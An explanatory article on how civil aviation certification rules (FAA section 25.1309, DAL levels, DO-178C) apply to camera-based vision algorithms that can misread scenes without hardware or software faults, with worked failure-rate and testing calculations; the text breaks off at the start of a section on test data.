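# Certifying vision algorithms for civil aircraft when they can fail with no hardware fault or software bug

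## How an airborne vision system is certified

A civil aircraft may not enter service until an aviation authority has approved its design by issuing a type certificate. The certificate covers the whole design, and so every aircraft built to it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues the certificate. Part 21 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs the procedure, and Part 25 contains the airworthiness standards for transport airplanes (Sovero 2026, *Aircraft Certification*). In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues type certificates under a parallel text, CS-25. A company adding equipment to an existing design applies for a supplemental type certificate, which covers only the change.

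Companies now want to add computer vision to aircraft. A camera needs no radio beacon on the ground and no satellite signal, so it could guide an aircraft at airports that lack landing aids, or where someone is jamming satellite navigation. But the certification system developed around part failures and engineering mistakes, and a vision algorithm can misread a scene without either.

### Rules, and accepted ways of meeting them

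A regulation sets the result a design must achieve. Section 25.1309 of Part 25, the most important rule for onboard systems, requires, among other things, that a failure condition (roughly, a dangerous state caused by failures or mistakes) be less likely the worse its effects are. The rule does not specify how a manufacturer should prove this, so the authority publishes an acceptable means of compliance, a method it has agreed in advance to accept.

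The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular, describes such a method for section 25.1309. The circular is not legally binding, and an applicant may propose a different method. Few would do so lightly, because the applicant must then persuade the FAA that the method is sound before any evidence produced with it counts. Following the circular does not guarantee approval either, because the FAA may ask for more if it finds that the method falls short of the rule in a particular case.

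Most of the detail sits one layer further down, in standards that industry committees write and the authorities recognise. Four of them matter here:

- ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and their systems: capturing the requirements, dividing functions among systems, and checking that the requirements are complete and correct.
- ARP4761A covers safety assessment. It contains the analysis methods, such as fault trees, which trace an unwanted outcome back to the combinations of failures that could produce it.
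- DO-178C covers software, from written requirements through source code to the program that runs on the aircraft.
- DO-254 does the same for electronic hardware, including custom and programmable chips.

These standards are still being updated. In June 2026, SAE International published its *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* to explain parts of the newest revision. Its contents are also recommendations, with no regulatory force. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a working group drawn largely from aerospace, rail and car companies, points out that committees wrote the standards before machine learning was a serious candidate for use on board, and that they cover its peculiarities poorly. EASA is drafting rules to fill the gap. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the agency published its first proposal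 in November 2025 and had yet to respond to the public comments in September 2026. A second proposal, applying the general rules to particular areas of aviation, is still to come.

### An aircraft that taxis by camera

*Challenges in the Certification of Computer Vision-Based Systems for Civil Aeronautics* (Boniol, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues, 2020) works through the example of a system that locates an aircraft as it taxis itself around an airport. The paper comes from ONERA, the French aerospace research laboratory.

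Two cameras are mounted rigidly side by side, a known distance apart. Both feed a visual odometer, which estimates how the aircraft has moved. The left camera also feeds a scene interpreter, which identifies landmarks, such as signs, and obstacles, such as vehicles or people. A third component, absolute localisation, combines the two results with a digital map of the area and data from other sensors, such as a satellite receiver and an inertial unit. It matches landmarks in the image to those on the map to calculate a position in world coordinates. This matching is needed because the motion estimate drifts as small errors accumulate, and recognising a sign at a known location corrects it.

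Visual odometry is geometry. ONERA's own version, eVO, starts by picking out small, high-contrast details in the left image, such as the corner of a building, and finding the same details in the right image. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one, so the shift gives the distance:

depth = (focal length × distance between the cameras) / shift

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a shift of 10 pixels means the object is 50 metres away. If a matching error gives a shift of 9 pixels instead, the calculated distance rises to about 56 metres. Repeating the calculation for many details produces a 3D cloud of points. As the aircraft rolls forward, eVO tracks those points from frame to frame and calculates the camera position and orientation that would account for where they now appear. It does this 20 times a second and rebuilds the cloud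 about once a second. The method assumes that the points are stationary.

Each position comes with a covariance matrix that estimates its likely error. Absolute localisation uses that estimate to weight the position. A wrong position is therefore dangerous mainly when its estimated error is small, because the rest of the system will discount a position whose estimated error is large.

Engineers use neural networks for scene interpretation, because nobody can write down geometric rules for what a baggage truck looks like from every side and in every light. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. The first layer takes the brightness values of the pixels, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. Each later layer does the same to the output of the layer before it.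 In networks for images, most layers apply one small filter at every place in the picture, so a truck on the left is processed the same way as a truck on the right. The network finally produces a set of boxes around objects, each with a category and a confidence score.

The weights come from training. Engineers collect a large set of pictures, the training data, and label each one with the right answer, such as "truck" or "person". They run the network on these pictures, measure how far its answers are from the right ones, and adjust the weights slightly to shrink the difference. They repeat this many times. Delseny and colleagues consider only networks that finish learning before the system enters service, as a reasonable first step towards certification. The weights of such a network stay fixed in flight, so the authority at least knows which function it is judging.

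That function may not exist in writing. Boniol and colleagues say that a complete formal description of what the network should do with every possible image is almost impossible, so the dataset has to serve as the description. They call this specification by examples. If no picture in the dataset shows a wet taxiway at dusk, the specification does not cover that case. This is a real loss for an authority used to checking a product against its written requirements. Visual odometry has less of this problem because its designers can at least state the geometry.

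### From the first hazard to the final assessment

Certification starts with a functional hazard assessment, before anyone has chosen an architecture. Safety engineers consider what would happen if the vision function stopped or gave a wrong result, and they assign each outcome to one of five severity classes. The table lists the classes with the limits from the FAA circular and the development assurance level (DAL) that usually goes with each. The DAL ranges from A, the strictest, to E and sets how rigorous the development must be.

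| Severity class | Typical effect | Limit on average probability per flight hour | Usual DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the airplane | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less, and never from a single failure | A |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins; serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
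| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins; possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins; some discomfort | On the order of 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |

The probability is an average over the whole fleet. It is the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur in the life of all airplanes of the type, divided by the total hours those airplanes will fly. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies 90 million hours. A condition with a probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour would occur about nine times in those hours, and one at 10⁻⁹ would most likely never occur.

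The limits are approximate. The FAA accepts a calculated probability as "on the order of" the limit if it is within a factor of two for major conditions, or a factor of three for hazardous and catastrophic ones. It also treats the limits as guidelines, so meeting them provides some evidence of compliance but not necessarily enough. The FAA began assigning probabilities in a 1982 circular because the number of safety-critical systems was growing and it did not want catastrophic accidents to increase as a result.

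For the taxiing system, Boniol and colleagues take the worst case to be an undetected position error, because the aircraft could then hit another vehicle or people on the taxiway. They class it as hazardous because it could cause serious injuries. An authority might well disagree, since the FAA counts two deaths as multiple fatalities, and an airliner that taxis into a crew bus or another airliner could easily kill more than that. Moving up one class would make the probability limit a hundred times stricter.

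The next step is the preliminary system safety assessment, in which engineers analyze whether a proposed architecture could meet the targets. Here the architecture consists of the two cameras, the odometer, the interpreter and the other sensors. The engineers give each component a share of the permitted risk and record the assumptions behind the calculation, especially which components fail independently of one another. If the architecture cannot meet the targets, they change it, typically by adding a redundant channel, and repeat the assessment.

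The next step is to assign each component a development assurance level (DAL). Manufacturers can estimate the probability that a part will wear out or burn out by counting how often it happens. They can't count design mistakes in the same way, and they can't test every possible state of a complex system to find them all. Authorities therefore require a degree of rigor that depends on the DAL, with more independent review and more thorough testing at DAL A than at DAL D. The severity of a failure sets the level, although a protective architecture may justify a lower one for some components. In the ONERA example, both the odometer and the interpreter get DAL B. A DAL records how carefully a component was developed, not how often it will be wrong, and a carefully developed vision algorithm can still be wrong often.

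The engineers then build the system, with programmers following DO-178C and circuit designers following DO-254. Both groups must be able to trace every piece of the design to a requirement. Engineers verify the design by review, analysis and test, working back up through the same levels from single modules to the integrated system to the aircraft. In the final system safety assessment, they check the assumptions from the preliminary assessment against the system as built. The authority reviews the work as it proceeds. For software, it usually holds four audits, called stages of involvement, which cover planning, development, verification and the final state.

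### Vision on board in 2026

Cameras are already common on airliners. According to Thys, Macabiau and colleagues in *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, these cameras help pilots keep track of their surroundings during approach, landing and taxiing, but rarely earn operational credit, which is permission to do something the crew could not otherwise do.

Enhanced-vision displays are the main exception. A camera in the nose, usually infrared, feeds a head-up display in the pilot's line of sight. US operating rules allow a trained crew to use that picture in place of natural vision for the last part of an approach, in some operations all the way to touchdown. The pilot has to identify the runway or its lights in the picture, and must go around if they disappear. The equipment only has to present a clear image that lines up with the outside world and does not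 lag behind it, because the pilot interprets the image. This makes it a useful precedent for cameras, mounts and displays, but a weak one for algorithms that do the interpreting. A pilot can see that glare has washed out the picture, whereas a neural network returns an answer, such as that the taxiway is empty, for any picture it is given.

Systems that do interpret the scene are mostly still in trials. Airbus' *Computer vision automated landing and embedded AI for tomorrow's cockpits* (2026) describes an application that finds the runway in camera images, and calls it "far from commercial certification". The company's Optimate project is closer to the ONERA example. Aerospace America reported that Airbus put automated-taxiing software on a truck with two cameras and a lidar (a laser range sensor), then drove it among the traffic at Paris Charles de Gaulle and two airfields in Toulouse for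 a total of 250 hours. The company did not release results. It plans to finish the project with an automated gate-to-gate mission on an A350 test aircraft.

According to the available reports, the product nearest to approval is PilotEye, which uses neural networks to spot other aircraft and warn the pilot. The avionics maker Avidyne applied for a supplemental type certificate in December 2021, with EASA reviewing alongside the FAA, according to *Behind the Scenes*, an article in Future Transport News by PilotEye's developer, Daedalean. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* reported in June 2025 that two of the four audits were complete and that certification should follow by December. In October 2025 the pilots' association AOPA still described PilotEye as seeking approval, and wrote that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation.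 The certification target for PilotEye is DAL C, one level below what the taxiing system would need, and the pilot still flies the aircraft and can look out of the window.

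## How the rules define failure and what they leave out

Section 25.1309 limits how often a failure condition may occur, so an applicant has to know what counts as a failure before calculating anything. For most equipment, that is easy to decide. In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with undetected contamination in a thrust reverser's control valve. The contamination and a later short circuit together caused the reverser to deploy in flight, and 223 people died. *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the FAA proposal that led to the current rule, cites the accident as an example.

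Engineers can analyze this sort of accident by putting the valve and the wiring in a fault tree, estimating how often each one fails, and scheduling inspections that would find the contamination earlier. A vision algorithm can give a wrong answer even when every part is as it left the factory, so an inspection would find no defect.

### The definitions

The current American definitions are in the FAA circular of August 2024. Five of the terms matter here:

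- A failure is an occurrence that affects a component, part or element so that it "no longer functions as intended". Both loss of function and malfunction count.
- An error is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, or an omission or wrong action by flight crew or maintenance staff. An error may cause a failure but is not itself a failure.
- An event is any occurrence or condition that affects the safety of the airplane. An external event has an origin distinct from the airplane, such as icing, a bird strike or a fire in someone's baggage. Sabotage and similar intentional acts do not count as external events.
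- A failure condition is a state that affects the airplane, its occupants or other people, and that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to. Engineers have to take account of the phase of flight, adverse conditions and external events when they describe it.
- A single failure is one failure, or any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent of each other.

The FAA's definition of a hazardous failure condition covers people outside the aircraft, such as a mechanic on the taxiway, which matters for an aircraft that taxis by camera. Two trade associations and the manufacturer Gulfstream asked the agency to replace "persons" with "occupants" in the definition. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule that revised section 25.1309, the agency refused because it means to include people who are not on board.

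In its 2022 proposal, the FAA used "event" only for occurrences with an outside origin, and added a note that neither errors nor events are failures. The note in the 2024 final text mentions only errors, probably because "event" now has a wider meaning and a failure is itself an occurrence that affects safety. The proposed definition of a single failure began with "any occurrence, or set of occurrences", which would have covered a burst of glare that disables two cameras. The final definition begins with "any failure", so it covers the glare only if the applicant first accepts that a washed-out picture is a failure.

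EASA defines failure, error and event in AMC 25.1309, the European counterpart of the circular. Its requirement is close to the American one, and *CS-25 Amendment 24* contains the same ban on catastrophic conditions that result from a single failure. EASA's guidance on flight controls also suggests that it reads "failure" broadly. The guidance lists a control surface moving without a command as a type of failure, and it covers cases caused by a loose object or by ice, which can move or jam a surface without breaking anything.

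Software teams work with a narrower definition. In DO-178C, and in DO-254 for hardware, a system or component has failed when it cannot "perform a function within specified limits", according to EASA's *The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020). The difference between this and performing "as intended" matters much more for a camera than for a fuel pump. For example, a specification might require the odometer's position to be correct to within two metres, up to a certain brightness. If the position is 20 metres off on a brighter day, the software has violated no limit, so it has not failed by the DO-178C definition. But the aircraft is in the wrong place, and a safety engineer who goes by the intended function would call this a failure.

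### The case for a third category

Boniol and colleagues write that safety engineers recognise two types of failure, random failures of hardware and systematic failures, which are software bugs. They argue that vision algorithms need a third type, which they call algorithm-associated hazards. These are ambiguous situations, inside or outside the system, in which an algorithm cannot behave correctly although the hardware and software are sound.

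The internal situations come from algorithms that use random numbers. Some of a visual odometer's matches between images are wrong, and many odometers remove them with RANSAC (random sample consensus). The algorithm draws a few matched points at random, calculates the camera motion that would explain them, and counts how many of the other points agree. It repeats this many times and keeps the motion that the most points agree with.

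The draw can be unlucky. If half of the matches are wrong and the algorithm draws 50 samples of three points each, the chance that every sample contains at least one wrong match is

(1 − 0.5³)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0013

or about 1 in 800. At 20 images a second, this would happen about 90 times an hour. With 200 samples the chance falls below 3 in a trillion per image, so more computing largely solves the problem as long as the share of wrong matches stays at one half. This hazard is random, yet no hardware has failed, and the program does exactly what its authors wrote. It doesn't fit the usual pair of categories, though an engineer can at least calculate how likely it is.

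No such formula exists for the external situations, because their frequency depends on what is in front of the camera. They are also the better test of whether the existing definitions are too narrow.

### Three scenes

Suppose the aircraft turns onto a taxiway at sunset, and glare washes out the part of the image that shows a baggage truck crossing. The scene interpreter reports an empty taxiway with a high confidence score. Boniol and colleagues give an overexposed image as an example of an algorithm-associated hazard. Under the FAA definition, however, this is an ordinary failure, because the interpreter is meant to find vehicles and no longer does. The definition does not require anything to break or the malfunction to outlast the glare.

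A pixel is supposed to read as white when it receives too much light, so the camera has not failed, but the interpreter has, because its intended function is to find the truck.

The sun also counts as an external event. Glare is not among the FAA's examples, but the list is open-ended and begins with atmospheric conditions. If nobody considered a low sun when writing the requirements, that omission is also an error. All three terms can apply to one incident because they describe an outside circumstance, a human mistake and the resulting malfunction.

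Calling the malfunction a failure makes the design harder to certify. In ONERA's design, the left camera feeds both the odometer and the interpreter, so glare could disrupt both at once. The FAA lists shared sensors and external events among the possible sources of common-cause failures. Unless the applicant can show that the odometer and interpreter malfunction independently, the two malfunctions count as a single failure. If the authority classed the outcome as catastrophic, that single failure would be enough to rule out the design.

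The applicant also cannot assume that sunsets are rare. Under the circular, engineers assign a probability of 1 to most conditions the airplane is designed for, such as flight in cloud. They may use a lower probability only if the FAA has already accepted one or if good statistics or service experience support it.

Moving objects cause a different problem. Suppose a line of buses passes close in front of a stationary aircraft. The odometer is tracking 300 points, 180 on the buses and 120 on the terminal behind them. It assumes that the points are stationary and finds the camera motion that fits most of them. The 180 points on the buses fit a camera sliding sideways, so the algorithm accepts that motion and discards the points on the terminal as bad data. If the buses are moving at 5 metres per second, the calculated position is off by 15 metres after three seconds. The estimated error stays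 small because so many points fit the same motion. Boniol and colleagues compare this to sitting in a stationary train and feeling it move when the train alongside pulls out.

This is also a malfunction, and therefore a failure by the FAA's definition. Whether it is a failure under DO-178C depends on the wording of the requirement. In a sample requirement from Boniol and colleagues, an odometer must report a high covariance whenever its output is wrong. The odometer beside the buses breaks that requirement because it reports a wrong position with a low covariance. If the requirement were only to find the motion that best fits the tracked points, the odometer would have met it.

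It is harder to say who made the error. The designers of this type of odometer know that it assumes stationary points, which is reasonable for a robot in an empty building. The installer makes the error by putting it on an aircraft that will wait beside moving buses, with no way to detect a wrong answer.

The buses could count as an external event, although ordinary traffic is unlike the lightning and bird strikes on the list. The circular comes very close to describing the problem where the FAA says the functional hazard assessment should consider "normal system responses to unusual and abnormal external factors". An odometer that works as designed but reports false motion is giving a normal response, so the text already covers at least some cases in which nothing is broken. Boniol and colleagues do not address this.

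In the last scene, someone deliberately places a patterned board beside the taxiway to make the interpreter report a clear path where there is an obstacle. The interpreter has malfunctioned, and the definition of failure makes no exception for deliberately caused malfunctions. But the pattern does not count as an external event, because the FAA excludes intentional acts from that term. The definitions therefore cover the malfunction but not its cause, and in practice applicants deal with deliberate interference under separate security rules.

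Excluding deliberate attacks makes sense for a probability calculation, since nobody can estimate how many times per flight hour a person will decide to attack an aircraft. But the exclusion fits vision badly. An advertisement on the side of a catering truck might happen to contain the same pattern an attacker would use, and safety engineers would then have to consider it. The camera would receive the same pixels in both cases, yet whether the scene belongs in the safety assessment would depend on the motive of whoever put the pattern there.

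### What engineers do in practice

All three scenes involve failures as the FAA defines them, so the circular is broader than Boniol and colleagues at ONERA suggest. It doesn't define "random failure" or "systematic failure". Their account is still a fair description of how engineers work.

Under the circular, engineers assess failures by calculating a probability per flight hour from all the contributing failures and events, mostly using component failure rates. For development mistakes, they rely on development assurance, which does not produce a number. The FAA also does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew or maintenance errors.

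These tools do not clearly cover a scene that the algorithm cannot handle. No component's failure rate includes it. If engineers classify it as an error, they leave it out of the calculation and trust that careful development has dealt with it.

The rules for latent failures show the same mismatch. A latent failure is one that nobody detects and no warning reveals when it occurs, and a wrong position with a small estimated error fits that definition. One way to control significant latent failures is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks at or below 1 in 1,000. A valve that fails once in a million hours would need a check at least every 1,000 hours. This works because a valve's condition can change, and a check can detect the change. An algorithm that can't see a truck at sunset has had that problem since training and will have it for the life of the aircraft. A power-up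 test or a maintenance visit would miss it because the software would still be exactly as the authority approved it.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

Someone who sees no need for a new category can point to paragraph (a)(1) of section 25.1309. It applies to all required equipment, and to any other equipment that could make the airplane less safe by working improperly. Such equipment must "perform as intended" in the conditions and surroundings in which the airplane operates. Descriptions of the rule, such as the encyclopedia entry *AC 25.1309-1*, often use the phrase "foreseeable operating conditions", which is not in the current paragraph. A table published with EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* summarizes the European equivalent as intended function "under all operating conditions".

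The missing word "foreseeable" makes little difference, because under the FAA's guidance applicants still have to consider the whole normal operating envelope in the flight manual and any external conditions that the airplane can reasonably be expected to encounter.

Boeing and the trade associations wanted to limit the paragraph to equipment whose function is "necessary for safe operation of the airplane". The FAA declined because the change would have excluded systems whose failure affects safety. The paragraph therefore covers a camera system that the crew could do without if its wrong outputs could steer the aircraft into a truck.

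On this view, the three scenes are foreseeable, because every airport has sunsets, buses and strange advertisements. If a vision system cannot handle them, either its requirements omitted them, which is an error, or it does not meet its requirements. In both cases the applicant has to fix the system or restrict its use, and calling the problem an algorithm-associated hazard adds nothing.

The circular provides good support for this reading. The FAA discusses predictive windshear systems, which warn of dangerous changes in the wind ahead. The software is complex, but its potential failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict. The list doesn't include causes. Engineers could write a similar list for the scene interpreter, with false objects, missed objects and no output, and assess the severity of each failure without considering its cause.

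Developers also already have a procedure for known weaknesses. If tests show that the interpreter misses trucks at sunset, for example, the developer files a problem report. Under the EASA guidance, the problem is "significant" if it could lead to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure condition. The developer should resolve such a problem before approval unless mitigation or justification makes the safety effect acceptable. The summary sent to the affected parties has to include the conditions in which the problem occurs.

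This argument is persuasive for conditions that somebody has identified but much weaker for the rest, starting with paragraph (a)(1). The FAA requires applicants to consider external conditions only up to the severity that certification standards and precedent have established. Lightning, icing and radio interference have decades of both. Standard environmental tests can show that a camera keeps working through vibration and heat, but not that the algorithm behind it recognises a truck against a low sun. For vision, paragraph (a)(1) therefore requires good performance in conditions that nobody has yet listed.

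Calling every gap a requirements error also assumes that someone could have written the right requirement. An engineer can specify a lightning strike by its current and duration, but it is almost impossible to describe completely what a neural network should do with every image, as the ONERA researchers said. Some scenes may not even have a right answer. Boniol and colleagues note that people also struggle to interpret an airport scene unambiguously in bad weather, and that even the question of whether there is an object on the runway may have no clear answer. After an accident, an investigator can always say truthfully that a requirement was missing, but that does not help the applicant find it beforehand.

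The problem-report procedure is also hard to apply to neural networks. For a significant problem, EASA expects the developer to determine the underlying technical cause. The cause of a conventional bug might be one line of code. When a neural network misses a truck at sunset, there may be no single weight responsible, and retraining the network on more pictures of trucks at sunset could make it worse at something else.

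The most serious objection to development assurance is that it gives no failure rate. The FAA defines development assurance as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected the errors. A vision algorithm that is wrong once in 100,000 encounters may have no error that anyone knows how to correct, and it will keep being wrong at about that rate.

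An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that undetected hardware failures cause the interpreter to miss a vehicle once in ten million flight hours, which just meets the limit for a hazardous condition. Suppose also that the interpreter misses one vehicle in 100,000 when the sun is low, which would be an excellent result, and that the aircraft meets one vehicle in a low sun every ten flight hours. The algorithm then adds a missed vehicle every million hours:

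0.1 encounters per hour × 10⁻⁵ misses per encounter = 10⁻⁶ misses per hour

The true rate is about eleven times the limit, assuming each miss leads to the hazardous condition. A fault tree that contains only hardware would still show the system as compliant.

The circular arguably does not permit this omission. Although an error is not a failure, the malfunction it causes is one, and the calculation is supposed to include every contributing failure. Engineers leave conventional software out because they have no good way to estimate how often an unknown bug will appear. That reason is weaker for vision, because developers routinely measure how often an algorithm is wrong on a set of test images. The measured rate may not hold at a real airport, but it is a better basis for argument than leaving the rate out, which implicitly assumes the algorithm is never wrong.

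So the FAA can probably demand an analysis of these cases without a new legal category. The ONERA proposal is more useful as an instruction to engineers, who would otherwise have little reason to look for scenes in which everything works but the answer is wrong. Boniol and colleagues want applicants to identify the situations to which each algorithm is sensitive and work out how its output goes wrong in each one. Both the situations and the errors depend on the algorithm as well as the airport. The passing buses corrupt the odometer's position estimate, for example, but do not stop the interpreter from recognising a bus. A lightning test stays the same when a manufacturer replaces the equipment inside the box, but the list of dangerous scenes can change when the manufacturer replaces a vision algorithm or retrains the same network.

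## Setting failure-rate targets and testing against them

If a misread scene counts as a failure, engineers have to include it in the probability calculation, so each vision function needs a numerical target. Boniol and colleagues set such targets for the taxiing system. They start from the hazardous limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for an undetected wrong position, and suppose that the preliminary safety assessment leads to two requirements besides DAL B:

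- The odometer and the interpreter may each give an undetected erroneous output with a probability below 10⁻⁴ per flight hour.
- No common failure may cause undetected erroneous outputs from both.

A wrong position does not count toward the odometer's allowed failure rate if it comes with a large estimated error. Similarly, detecting a truck that isn't there does not count toward the interpreter's allowed failure rate if the detection has a low confidence score.

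### How many failures it may take

Boniol and colleagues also set a minimum number of failures. In general, they require that losing a function take at least a triple failure if the result is catastrophic and at least a double failure if it is hazardous. In their taxiing example, where a wrong position is hazardous, they instead require that "no double failure" lead to one, which would mean at least three failures. This seems inconsistent with their own design, in which simultaneous errors in the odometer and the interpreter, a double failure, could produce a wrong position. They probably meant that no single failure should be enough to cause one.

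The FAA circular is more lenient than either version. It prohibits single failures only for catastrophic conditions, and even there it can allow a combination of two failures that is improbable enough. For hazardous conditions, it limits the probability but sets no minimum number of failures. One vision algorithm would therefore be enough if the applicant could show that it gives an undetected wrong position less than once in ten million hours. Nobody can show that today, so the second channel is used to meet the probability limit.

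The limit applies to taxiing separately from the rest of the flight. When a failure condition can arise in only one phase of flight, the FAA requires engineers to divide its probability per flight by one hour, not by the length of the flight. An aircraft that taxis for 20 minutes per flight is therefore allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ for those 20 minutes, whether it then flies for one hour or ten. To keep the arithmetic simple, we will suppose that it taxis for a full hour.

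### When both channels are wrong together

If the two channels fail independently, the chance that both give an undetected wrong output in the same hour is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

This is a tenth of the limit, so the rest can be allotted to map errors and hardware failures. The figure is pessimistic in one respect, because it includes any two errors in the same hour, even if they don't overlap. If each error lasted ten seconds, the two would overlap about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ times per hour.

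Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the system detects when one channel is wrong and the other is right. This is difficult because the odometer estimates motion and the interpreter identifies objects, so software can compare the two only when a mapped landmark is in view. On a long stretch without signs, a wrong motion estimate goes undetected unless the satellite receiver or another sensor contradicts it, and the risk on that stretch is closer to 10⁻⁴ than to 10⁻⁸.

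Shared causes do much more damage. Let β be the share of each channel's failures that strike both channels at once. The rate of undetected wrong positions is then about

(1 − β)² × 10⁻⁸ + β × 10⁻⁴

| Share of failures that strike both channels (β) | Undetected wrong positions per hour | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁸ | One tenth |
| 0.09% | 10⁻⁷ | Equal |
| 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 10 times |
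| 10% | 10⁻⁵ | 100 times |

The design misses its target if more than about 9 in 10,000 failures are shared, or 29 in 10,000 with the factor of three that the FAA tolerates for hazardous conditions. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, 9 in 10,000 is one shared failure in about 11 million hours. Because the sun sets at every airport every day, the design can meet its target only if glare almost never misleads both channels without at least one of them reporting low confidence. The same applies to fog. A fog bank might count against the target if it leaves a few misleading shapes in view, but not if it leaves the interpreter with nothing to report and the odometer with a large estimated error, in which case the aircraft stops.

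Even channels with no shared weakness can break the limit if they fail in the same conditions. Suppose that the aircraft meets strong glare in 1% of its taxiing hours, that each channel gives an undetected wrong output in 1% of those hours, and that neither is ever wrong otherwise. Each channel then meets its target exactly, since 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴. Suppose also that within those hours, an error in one channel makes an error in the other no more likely. The chance that both are wrong in a given hour is

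0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

which is ten times the limit. The product 10⁻⁸ is right only when failures are spread evenly over all conditions. If they all fall within some fraction of the operating hours, the joint rate is 10⁻⁸ divided by that fraction, so the design misses its target whenever the fraction is below a tenth. For cameras, that is probably the normal case.

This is also why duplicating equipment adds little. A second identical camera protects against a broken cable or a dirty lens, but the same glare from the sun will saturate both cameras. Two copies of one network give the same answer to the same picture, so they share every algorithmic error. Networks with different designs do somewhat better, but if they were trained on the same pictures, they are likely to struggle with whatever those pictures lacked. A sensor that works on another physical principle helps more. For example,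 glare doesn't affect a satellite navigation receiver, although the receiver can't detect a baggage truck.

### Credit for rare conditions

The glare calculation assumed that the applicant may use 1% as the probability of glare. The FAA usually assigns a probability of 1 to conditions the airplane is designed for, and on that basis the system has to meet its target during glare. The two channels in the example are both wrong in one out of every 10,000 hours of glare, a thousand times the limit.

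An appendix to the circular lists conditions for which applicants may use a lower figure without further justification. For example, a headwind above 25 knots during takeoff or landing has an accepted probability of 1 in 100 flights in one source and 5 in 1,000 in another. Ordinary icing has a probability of 1. The list has no entry for low sun, glare or fog, so an applicant would have to justify a figure for each and should get the authority to agree to it early.

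The frequency of low sun is easier to estimate than that of most conditions, because the sun's position relative to a taxiway can be calculated from the date, the time and the taxiway's direction. Combining this with airline schedules and records of cloud cover could give a reasonable estimate of how often aircraft meet glare. But a fleet-wide average would be far too low for an operator whose flights all leave at dawn on an east-facing taxiway.

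The FAA also warns applicants to account for any dependence between the environmental condition and the failure. Multiplying the 1% chance of glare by the average joint failure rate of 10⁻⁸ would give 10⁻¹⁰, which is 10,000 times too low because glare causes the failures. The calculation has to use the failure rate during glare. If the failure condition were catastrophic, taking credit for the low probability of glare would hardly help, because the FAA generally does not accept a single failure combined with an environmental condition. It makes an exception only for environmental conditions that are extremely remote, which does not cover a sunset.

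### From hours to images

Safety engineers state targets per hour, but developers usually measure a network's errors per image. At 20 images a second, an hour contains 72,000 images. If every wrong image counted as a failure, the allowance per image would be

10⁻⁴ / 72,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁹

or one wrong image in 720 million. A network that is right on 99.9% of images would be wrong 72 times an hour. On this reading no existing network comes anywhere near the target.

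The conversion wrongly treats each image as an independent trial. An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second moves half a metre between images, so each image is almost the same as the last. If an interpreter missed a truck in 1% of images and the misses were independent, the chance of missing it in 20 images in a row would be 10⁻⁴⁰. The real chance is much higher because errors come in runs, since the glare that hides the truck in one image will still be there a twentieth of a second later. If a typical run lasts five seconds, or 100 images, a target of 10⁻⁴ runs per hour allows a fraction of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ of images to be wrong, a hundred times the earlier figure.

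For the interpreter, perhaps only long runs of errors matter. Software that tracks objects over time can keep track of a truck through one bad image, and the aircraft moves only half a metre in the meantime. A single error matters more for the odometer because it adds up small movements. If one step is wrong by half a metre, the position stays half a metre off until a landmark corrects it, even if every later step is correct.

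The applicant has to define a failure before counting any. A failure could mean that the interpreter misses a vehicle within 100 metres for more than a second, or that a position is more than two metres off although its estimated error is small. The same recording can give very different failure rates under different definitions, and the applicant might be tempted to choose a favourable one after seeing the results.

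### What a clean test record proves

If failures arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of no failures in *n* hours is e^(−rate × *n*), which falls to 5% when the rate is about 3/*n*. After *n* hours without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

Supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour takes 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, or about three and a half years for one vehicle driving day and night. Supporting 10⁻⁷ takes 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years. A single failure raises the 30,000 hours to about 47,000. If the developers then retrain the network to fix the cause, strictly speaking the count starts again, because the network is new. Even if the software made no mistakes, the 250 hours that Airbus drove around three French airfields would show only that its failure rate was below about one in 83 hours.

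Splitting the job between two channels reduces the required testing from 30 million hours to 30,000 hours per channel, but only if shared failures stay below 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Testing that limit directly would take 33 million hours, which is as impractical as testing the original rate. The applicant therefore has to defend the claim that the channels are independent with engineering arguments about what could make both channels fail at once.

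Targets of around 10⁻⁴ are at least feasible to test. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) describe a network they developed to find the runway in camera images at Xwing, a company working on autonomous cargo aircraft. Their target is 10⁻⁴ missed runways per approach. They treat a missed runway as a major condition, for which the FAA limit is ten times stricter, but a component can have a looser target if other parts of the system catch its mistakes. Xwing's own airline made more than 400 flights a week with 35 small aircraft. With a camera on each aircraft, the fleet could record 30,000 approaches in about 75 weeks. Testing a target of 10⁻⁷ per approach would take the same fleet more than 1,400 years.

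### Whether the test data resemble the real world

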